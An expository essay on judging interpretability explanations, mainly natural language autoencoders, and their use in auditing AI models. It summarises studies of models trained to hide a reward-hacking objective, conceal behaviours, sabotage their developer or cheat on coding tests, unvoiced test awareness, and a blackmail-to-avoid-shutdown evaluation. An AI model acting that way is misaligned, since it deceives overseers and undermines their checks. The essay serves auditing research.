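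The defender can add that experiment to the test, and then others, but each one requires the description to include more of the mechanism. A description that correctly predicted the result of every combination of interventions would have to contain the equivalent of a wiring diagram, and the two sides would then have little to disagree about.

Since nobody can test every combination, the mechanist's other complaint is harder to answer. Most current tests amplify features, often far beyond their usual range. The output score, for example, adds ten times the activation of the strongest feature on the prompt. Suppose a feature's activation never exceeds 8 on real text, but a later neuron responds to it only above 20. Amplifying the feature to 80 makes the model write about war, but ablating it does nothing, because the neuron never responds to it in normal use. The explanation "promotes talk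 of war" would correctly predict the effect of amplification, but it would mislead an engineer trying to stop the model from talking about war.

Someone who knew the route would know about the threshold and could predict both results after testing only one. Without that knowledge, success with one kind of intervention is weak evidence about another, just as a good score on web pages is weak evidence about other text. An engineer who plans to ablate a feature should therefore test ablation on the kind of text the model will handle.

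## Can a text that recovers an activation still be false about the model?

A feature is one direction among many, so even a perfect description of it covers very little of what a layer encodes at a given moment. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, describes a layer's whole activation on one token in a few short paragraphs. Researchers judge each text by how accurately a second model can rebuild the activation from it. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), explains that they use this test because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so they can't check the text directly.

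This is the most ambitious form of the predictive view, since the text has to predict thousands of numbers instead of one. But the test is easier in another way, because a feature description has to generalise to new inputs, whereas an NLA writes a new text for each activation, and that text only has to fit that activation.

### From an activation to a text and back

An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation inserted in place of the numbers for one word, and writes the text. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the text, and a learned linear map turns the reconstructor's activation on the last token into a guess at the original activation.

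The researchers scale every activation to length 1 and train the two copies together to minimise the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\big[\|h - R(z)\|^2\big],$$

where $h$ is an activation, $z$ is a text that the verbaliser $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\big[\|h - \bar h\|^2\big]},$$

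where $\bar h$ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. If guessing the average produces an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA explains 70% of the variance.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error. It writes several texts for the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the ones that led to smaller errors. But a fresh copy of the model has never been given an activation in place of a word, and it writes nonsense when it is. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each snippet broke off. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.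 Claude was given only the text, not the activations, so its summaries were guesses.

### What keeps the texts readable

Nothing in the loss requires a text to be true. Suppose that a verbaliser writes "Texas" for activations about Texas and "California" for those about California. Now let the verbaliser swap the two words, and let the reconstructor swap them back before reading. The loss stays the same, although every text is now false. This works for any rule $\pi$ that exchanges texts one for one, because

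$$R\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = R(z).$$

Under this rule, gibberish could even replace English, because the loss favours texts that distinguish one activation from another, in any code the two copies share.

The warm start and a penalty keep the code close to English. The penalty grows as the verbaliser's choice of words drifts from what it would have written just after the warm start. In some early runs without a warm start, the texts became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The reconstructor's starting point probably also helps, because it begins as a copy of a model that reads English, in which the word "Texas" already produces something like the right activation.

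These measures seem to have prevented a private code so far. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the texts, shuffled their points or translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, had an outside model reword the texts of an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% as far as swapping in a text from another conversation would have, although about 5% of rewrites moved it more than 25% as far. But codes can develop. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained tiny NLAs on artificial stories whose facts were all known. In all five runs, the reconstructor came to depend on wording that was false. A separately trained reconstructor mostly didn't depend on that wording, so it was a convention between the two copies.

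Readable text can still be false, and training doesn't reliably correct it. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained one natural language autoencoder (NLA) in the usual way and another from summaries that Claude had deliberately filled with false statements. The usual NLA explained 70% of the variance in the activations, and the other explained 68%. A judge model rated 7.6% of the usual NLA's claims as true of the passage, down from 21% at the start of training. It rated 0.7% of the other NLA's claims as true.

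Training removes some falsehoods. Zhang and Turner added a sentence to every summary declaring that Carthage must be destroyed, and the sentence disappeared from the NLA's texts within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. It was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. A false statement can help if it varies with the activation, and so can a single true detail among many false ones. Claude nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly, even when told to invent things. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each summary, which was about the last word, explained 67% of the variance.

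### False claims that cost almost nothing

Anthropic's NLAs also produce false claims, which researchers call confabulations. One NLA's output for a passage about Korean historical records included the false claim that the passage mentioned a particular source. According to figures that Zhang and Turner cite for the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, the input passages supported 64% of its claims about themes, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

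In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three other models, all open. An index combining unsupported claims and writing defects rose with the variance explained, with correlations of 0.78, 0.90 and 0.96. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support between 76% and 93% of the claims. Some of the unsupported claims may still be true of the model, for example if they describe its predictions about the text that follows. The NLAs' texts were also informative, since a judge model given only the NLA's text picked the passage's real continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

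If false claims don't help reconstruction, more training ought to remove them. To see whether they help, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the passage hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Both trends were noisy, so the reconstructor is only a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that the results reflect how close a claim is to the passage's subject, not whether it is true. If the score measured truth, they say, deleting a related false claim would hurt no more than deleting an unrelated one. On their account, deleting true claims hurts most because true claims are usually closest to the subject.

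Denamganaï tested this by changing claims instead of deleting them. One text described a user asking about trademark compliance, and the altered version only replaced "trademark" with "copyright". In each comparison, the better text was the one from which the reconstructor produced a guess closer to the real activation. The original did better in all 320 comparisons with a text from another conversation, but in only 60% of comparisons with a version that had one altered claim, and that sample was small enough that the true figure could be 50%. On average, altering a claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while light rewording that preserved every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees, so a false text in nearly the same words scored better than a true one in slightly different words.

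The 60% figure may be too pessimistic, because Denamganaï assumed that the NLA's original claims were true. Many of them probably weren't, and when both claims are false the comparison has no right answer. But a different method gave a similar result. Dingeto flipped about 1,500 specific claims in another NLA for the same model and found that reconstruction clearly depended on only about 2% of them. The test misses some real dependence, so the true figure is higher. Reconstruction still worked when the text was paraphrased but got much worse when the content words were hidden, which suggests that it relies mainly on the gist.

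*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026), which independently introduced nearly the same method, had reported the first half of this pattern. Its texts identified their own activations among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this to show that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good.

The loss can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues give the example of an activation that is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. For a guess $u$ of length 1, the expected squared error is $2 - 2\,u \cdot \mu$, where $\mu$ is the average of the directions still possible. The four directions average to zero, so the expected error is 2. A text that correctly narrows them to left or right still leaves an average of zero, so it doesn't reduce the expected error. The researchers also tried a reward based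 on how well the text helps remove noise from the activation, which does reward such a text. For Gemma 3 12B, this lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% at about the same usefulness.

### Identifying and characterising

All these checks test claims about the passage the model was reading. Explaining why a model acted as it did requires claims about what the activation does, and those are harder to check. Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstructing the activation from a text can't show that these claims are true.

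Their example is a text which states that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second characterises it by stating what it does. Deleting the second clause, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as it changed the reconstructor's output. A false clause that pointed to the same region of activation space would score as well as a true one. In the terms used for features, the text could be sufficient for reconstruction without being faithful.

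Šekrst and Geld accept that characterising words can change the reconstruction, so their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to the characterising part is too strong. Their argument shows only that the score doesn't measure whether those words are true.

Describing an activation's role correctly may improve reconstruction only slightly, because the loss weights information by how much it varies, not by how much it affects the output. A defender of reconstruction could argue that if an activation makes the model soften bad news, it presumably contains information that later layers use to do this, so a text that mentions the information should lead to a better guess. That is plausible, but suppose the direction that controls the softening accounts for only 1% of the variance. A text could leave it out and still explain 80%. An idle feature, like the second of the two Texas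 features, could account for more of the variance, and mentioning it would then improve the text's score more.

NLA texts also rarely make explicit claims about causes. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent find odd behaviours in real conversations and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a programming function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30. Another model then predicted whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Reading NLA texts didn't improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The texts usually mentioned both the thing edited and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. So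 a reader who wants a cause usually has to infer it from the themes in the text, and the score doesn't test that inference either.

Even a correct text may contain no information that isn't already in the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations gave no information beyond what the describing model could get directly from the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model with the full input would probably do well on their tests too.

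### From rabbit to mouse

Two experiments by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seem to count against Šekrst and Geld, because editing an NLA's text changed what Claude Opus 4.6 did. In one, Claude had to complete a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". It would normally end the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's text for the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original text $z$ and the edited text $z'$ through the reconstructor and steered Claude with the difference:

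$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \to h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, Claude stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

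Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering might simply have made that word more likely. The other experiment avoids this problem. A user asked Claude for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text for the token at the end of the formula, and steered Claude at that token. Claude then gave odd answers more often than when steered in a random direction, and it still always answered with a number. The researchers concluded that the text had captured what Claude believed about the situation before it chose. However, Claude's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

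Šekrst and Geld reply that the edited words pick out a different region of activation space, so the reconstructor produces an activation from that region. The evidence for what the activation does in Claude comes from steering Claude and watching its answers, not from the reconstruction score. They also read the reward experiment more cautiously. Adding the difference may work like adding a sentence to the prompt that says even numbers carry a penalty. The result then shows that the activation affects the choice, but the activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain answers, since all three would respond to steering in the same way.

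Their reply is right about the score. But the experiments still give some reason to take NLA texts seriously, because a method trained only on reconstruction produced words that pointed to something Claude used. The texts are therefore a good source of hypotheses, which is how Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using them.

### How far the argument reaches simulation scores

Simulation scores have the same central weakness, as the two accounts of the full-stop neuron showed, and Šekrst and Geld make the connection themselves. If a feature description read "active on apologies, where the model decides to soften bad news", the simulator would need only the part about apologies to predict the activations, so the description could score well even if the claim about the model's decision were false.

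But the argument is weaker against a description that only claims to cover a feature's inputs. "Active on full stops" has no characterising clause, so it can only be wrong about when the feature is active. Simulation is also better than reconstruction at finding such errors. The same description is tested on many texts, so a false claim has more chances to fail, although the "2001" example shows that it may still go undetected if the texts are badly chosen. The simulator is also usually an ordinary language model that wasn't trained alongside the explainer, so swapping "Texas" and "California" would sharply lower the score.

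A text that allowed perfect reconstruction of an activation would preserve everything that later layers could use from it, including whatever causes the behaviour, which a perfect simulation score for one feature doesn't guarantee. Current NLAs are well short of this, since they miss 20 to 40% of the variance and nobody knows how much the missing part affects the output. Even perfect reconstruction would guarantee only that the rebuilt activation matches the original, and the text could still describe that activation falsely.

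### Testing the characterising clause

Šekrst and Geld propose a remedy that uses the same tools as the rabbit experiment. A researcher edits only the characterising clause and runs both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score never supported the clause, and the researcher marks it as unverified. If it does change, the researcher steers the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and checks whether its behaviour changes to match. For example, changing "soften bad news" to "state bad news bluntly" should make the model blunter. They also want NLAs to report identifying and characterising clauses separately, so that readers can see which part the score supports.

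The remedy is easy to apply and would catch many empty clauses, but a positive result would face the objection that Šekrst and Geld raise against the reward experiment. The model may become blunt because the added direction represents bluntness, regardless of what the original activation was doing. A better test would subtract what the original clause contributed, $R(\text{text with the clause}) - R(\text{text without it})$, and check whether the softening stops. Researchers should also subtract the contribution of a false clause, such as the one about social class. If that stops the softening too, the test can't distinguish the two accounts.

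Small differences are another problem because the steering formula rescales every difference to the same length. In Denamganaï's experiments, changing one token moved the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, a distance of 0.028 for activations of length 1, while the reconstruction was already 22 degrees from the real activation. Steering at a strength of 0.5 would magnify that difference about 18 times, along with any error in it. Researchers should therefore report how far the edit moved the reconstruction before steering, and compare its effect with that of equally small edits that don't change the meaning.

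The test also requires a behaviour to observe. It is fairly clear how a model should act differently if it stops softening bad news, but much less clear what behaviour to expect if the clause is "the model suspects that this is a test", which is the kind of claim auditors most want to check.

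## What auditing and trust require

An auditor checks a model for behaviour that its developers didn't intend or don't know about. Descriptions of the model's features or activations can suggest what might be wrong, help to confirm a suspicion, or help to show that nothing is wrong. A description that is good enough for the first use may be much too weak for the other two.

### Finding, confirming and ruling out

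A description used to suggest a hypothesis only has to be right often enough to be worth checking. If one lead in ten is right and each takes ten minutes to check, an auditor will find a real problem every 100 minutes on average, and the false leads do little harm. Sam Marks, who works on auditing at Anthropic, argues that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already.

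Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA, which describes activations in words, on five of these transcripts. Its texts repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model wrote any of it. In the Russian case, the mentions began before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". These results made them suspect faulty training data, and they later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. NLA texts get many details wrong, but that mattered little here because the researchers could check this lead against the training data.

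To confirm a hypothesis, an auditor needs a description specific enough to be wrong and a test that could show it to be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give the example of a model that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and makes the doctor male. Suppose that one neuron determines this choice, and that in the available texts all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. "Active on doctors" and "active on men" then get the same simulation score, but only the first implies that the model is biased. Ablating the neuron wouldn't show which description is right, because the neuron produces the masculine form in both cases. The auditor needs different inputs, such as a sentence about a man who isn't a doctor. A good test of which inputs activate the neuron can therefore provide the needed confirmation, provided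 that someone has also shown that the neuron affects the output.

Ruling out a problem requires much more. Some feature has to correspond to the problem, its description has to mention the problem, and the auditor's texts have to activate the feature. A simulation score is evidence only about the description. Marks thinks many researchers were excited about sparse autoencoders because they hoped for "enumerative safety", which would require an exhaustive and highly accurate account of what a model computes.

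### The auditing game

To measure how well auditing tools work, researchers need a model whose problem they already know. Marks and colleagues built one in 2025 for an auditing game, in which investigators must find a hidden objective that someone deliberately trained into the model. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that did whatever it believed a reward model would score highly. (A reward model grades another model's answers during training.)

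Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the target acquired this objective. Its training text included invented documents about a supposed Oxford research paper that listed 52 biases shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and others were dangerous, such as scoring responses lower when they advise people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so. An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found a symptom, but to win, the auditor must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit the errors of reward models.

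*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found the objective in the original auditing game. People can't play again once they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) used AI agents. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time. The agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, and pooling findings from many runs raised the success rate to 42%.

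Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were key to winning. However, agents with a sparse autoencoder succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the invented documents and failed when it didn't. The autoencoder may therefore have been little more than an indirect way of searching those documents. That would be a serious limitation, because a real problem may come from very rare data or from no particular data at all.

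Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained a new autoencoder and an NLA on generic text alone. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no information about the game. It could always prompt the target, and in different runs it also had the autoencoder, the NLA, a search tool for the training data, or some combination of these. It had to report the root cause of the misbehaviour and as many of the resulting behaviours as it could find.

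Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports against a fixed set of rules. Two of the researchers had first graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rules until the automatic grades matched their own. They also added a rule crediting evidence from inside the model, because the older rules favoured evidence from training data. The change is reasonable, but it probably helps tools like NLAs.

Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, agents with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the response, and found texts describing the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases.

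The autoencoder didn't reliably help in any condition. It had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but the agents' reports cited no feature for reward-model bias itself. A simulation score can't reveal this kind of gap, because even a perfect description of the chocolate feature might not have brought the auditor any closer to the hidden objective.

NLAs also raised the win rate when agents could search all the training data. They made no difference when agents could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, because search alone already worked well there. NLAs did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours agents found, but mainly helped an agent connect a behaviour it had already noticed to its cause.

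The NLA had two advantages in this game. It started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper. An auditor could do the same with a real model. But the researchers also trained the NLA on a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, NLA texts often mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to read.

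### Fifty-six more models

One game can't show how well a tool works in general. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 target models from the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the targets not to confess. Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

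With ordinary conversation alone, it won 35.5% of the time. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any type of target. The three best tools used another model to write many varied prompts and didn't look inside the target. The most successful of them, which had the target continue plain text instead of chatting, reached 58.0%. On the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and received the stricter training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

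The autoencoder did help with one target, a model sceptical of laws regulating AI. Conversation alone revealed this in 1 of 16 runs. With the autoencoder, the agent saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. Two of the tools that used varied prompts succeeded in 15.

Another target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given test cases. The autoencoder found a clearly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. The feature's description identified the kind of text the model was reading, and most models that read programming problems don't cheat. A description of what the feature made the model do might have been a better clue.

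### Features against a simple probe

An auditor who already knows what to look for can train a classifier to find it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared how well sparse autoencoder features and a linear probe detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B. A linear probe learns a single direction from labelled activations.

The researchers made the task difficult. Some harmful prompts came with a jailbreak, wording meant to trick a model into complying. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The final test used different datasets, new jailbreaks and new harmless requests. They measured the classifier's performance with AUROC, the probability that it gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one.

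The probe scored 1.0 on prompts like those in its training and about 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. Single features did much worse and couldn't properly separate the training prompts. About 20 features together could separate them, but did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought a few interpretable features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. The autoencoder had also lost relevant information, since a probe trained on its reconstructions did about 0.04 to 0.05 worse on the unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the real activations.

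Features were more useful for checking the data. One of the best at separating the two groups was active on question marks, and the researchers realised that only the harmless examples contained questions. They fixed this before making the comparison, which helped the probe as well. An accurate input-side description was enough here, because the fault was in the texts and it didn't matter how the model used the feature. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results with simpler methods, both for finding accidental patterns and for detecting poor data.

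Marks disputed this reading of the DeepMind comparison, arguing that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a probe because the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A DeepMind researcher replied that such a large performance gap still suggested the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. Either way, the result is a good reason to use a probe to detect harmful intent.

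A probe needs labelled examples, so auditors can't train one to detect an objective they haven't discovered. Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where labelled data are hard to collect. For example, it might help distinguish a model that gives the answer it thinks is correct from one that gives the answer it thinks people believe, since the two often give the same answer.

### Suspicions the model doesn't voice

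Auditors also lack labelled examples of evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5's clean test results hard to trust. Some models say when they suspect a test, but a model could suspect one without saying so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for unspoken awareness of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. They took 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and had the NLA describe the activation on each. A grader then checked the descriptions, and the whole transcript counted as aware if at least one of them referred to a test.

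By this measure, Claude was aware of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% on an evaluation of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark. The rate in real conversations on Claude.ai was below 1%.

Nobody can observe the belief directly, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when the belief should have changed. The measure was generally higher on evaluations than in real use, as expected. They then steered Claude with a direction for being tested, found by comparing a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. Adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure on all six evaluations they tried. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts from eleven evaluations to seem more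 realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some state in Claude distinguishes tests from real use, but they deny that these results show the state is a belief about being tested. A state that encoded artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond the same way. One rewritten prompt supports their point. It turned a chemistry question with four lettered options into a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The change removed a reason to suspect a test, but it also removed the exam format, so both explanations predict a lower score.

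The effect of steering is harder to attribute to format, because the prompt stays the same. But the direction came partly from a prompt about testing, so it may carry the topic of tests without any belief. An NLA would then mention tests because the researchers had added that topic to the activation.

Real conversations that look like tests might help, such as those where students paste in multiple-choice questions. If the measure stayed low on these, format would be a poor explanation. A high score would be harder to interpret, because Claude might mistake the conversation for a test.

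A developer who wants more realistic evaluations can use the measure to choose between two versions of a prompt without knowing whether the underlying state is a belief. But someone deciding whether Claude behaved well only because it suspected a test needs to know whether the state is a belief and whether it affected the behaviour.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons, partly because the rule of counting a transcript on the strength of one text in 50 is arbitrary. If the NLA wrongly mentioned a test in one text out of every 1,000, and the errors were independent, the proportion of transcripts counted as aware by mistake would be

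$$1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.049,$$

or almost 5%. The low figure for real conversations shows that such errors are rarer there, but they could be more common on text that resembles an exam.

The measure can also miss Claude's awareness that it is being tested. In one evaluation, where Claude could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing an engineer, Claude voiced suspicion of a test more often than the NLA measure detected it. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand will often miss the passage where Claude voices its suspicion. Even the NLA texts for tokens next to such a passage didn't express suspicion.

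### One bad transcript in a thousand

A company might use a description as an alarm, flagging any transcript that activates a feature described as "plans to deceive the user". Suppose that the alarm catches 90% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones, and that one transcript in 1,000 is bad. The probability that a flagged transcript is bad is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.018 .$$

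Out of 100,000 transcripts, 100 are bad. The alarm flags 90 of them, but it also flags 4,995 good ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged transcripts are bad.

The same alarm would look excellent in a typical test. If half the test transcripts were bad, about 95% of its flags would be right. In actual use, the alarm would have to flag no more than about 0.09% of good transcripts for half its flags to be right. A few hundred test transcripts aren't enough to measure a rate that low.

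If one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, even a probe as good as DeepMind's, with an AUROC of 0.999, would on average score about one harmless prompt above each harmful one.

An alarm like this could still help reviewers decide which transcripts to read. About one in 57 flagged transcripts would be bad, compared with one in 1,000 chosen at random. If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would leave 81 bad transcripts and about 250 good ones flagged, so nearly a quarter of the flagged transcripts would be bad.

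How much checking a flag needs also depends on how it will be used. Šekrst and Geld would let researchers explore with unconfirmed NLA texts, as long as they report how often the texts are wrong. In an audit, they would require a claim about an activation's effect to pass an intervention test before auditors record it. The same requirement seems sensible for a flag that might lead a company to withdraw a model.

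### When an audit finds nothing

Trusting a model because an audit found nothing is reasonable only if the audit would probably have found a problem that was there. Suppose that there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that an audit finds such an objective 15% of the time, which is the best result for NLAs without training data. Even if the audit never raises a false alarm, the probability of a hidden objective after a clean result is

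$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.85}{0.1 \times 0.85 + 0.9} \approx 0.086 .$$

The risk has fallen only from 10% to 8.6%. It would fall to about 6% with the 42% success rate of Anthropic's pooled agents. Repeating the audit helps only if different runs fail for different reasons, and an autoencoder with no feature for the objective will lack one in every run.

High average scores can make a catalogue seem more complete than it is. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most features respond to particular pairs of words and a small remainder accounts for all of the reconstruction. Suppose that 99,000 easily described features score 0.9 and 1,000 obscure ones score 0.1, for an average of 0.89. If the obscure features account for 95% of all activity, weighting each score by how often its feature is active lowers the average to 0.14.

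Weighting features by activity better measures how well the descriptions cover ordinary text. But it gives almost no weight to a feature that is active only when a model has a chance to deceive its developers, which may be the feature an auditor most needs to understand. Another feature might be active both in those situations and on ordinary passages about exams, and be described as "exams and grading". That description would score well because the test texts would contain plenty of passages about exams and probably no chances to deceive developers.

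An autoencoder may also have no feature for a given problem. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial data from features they had chosen, and found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. The proportion for real models is unknown because nobody has a list of their true features, but DeepMind's experiment shows that an autoencoder can lose information about something as important as harmful intent.

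NLAs don't depend on a fixed list of features, but each one reads a single layer and misses part of that layer's activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, can't be put into words. Running an NLA on every token also takes too much computation to be practical beyond about 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts of a long transcript to read. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who have heard that NLAs reveal a model's thoughts will consider a model cleared if its NLA produces no incriminating text.

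Most auditing games don't test whether auditors can recognise a safe model, because every target has a planted problem and auditors are told to find it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, also included harmless models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. This is the right kind of test, but five models are too few to estimate error rates. A method that caught only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage, and the researchers claim only that their audit would catch overt sabotage by current Claude models.

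A stronger test would use many more models, some harmless and some trained to conceal a problem, and auditors who didn't know how many there were of each. Planted problems might still be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small and interpretable part of it, whereas a problem that arose during ordinary training could be spread more widely. Until researchers know how much this matters, a clean audit supports only the claim that these tools find planted problems of a certain kind at a certain rate and found none in the audited model.
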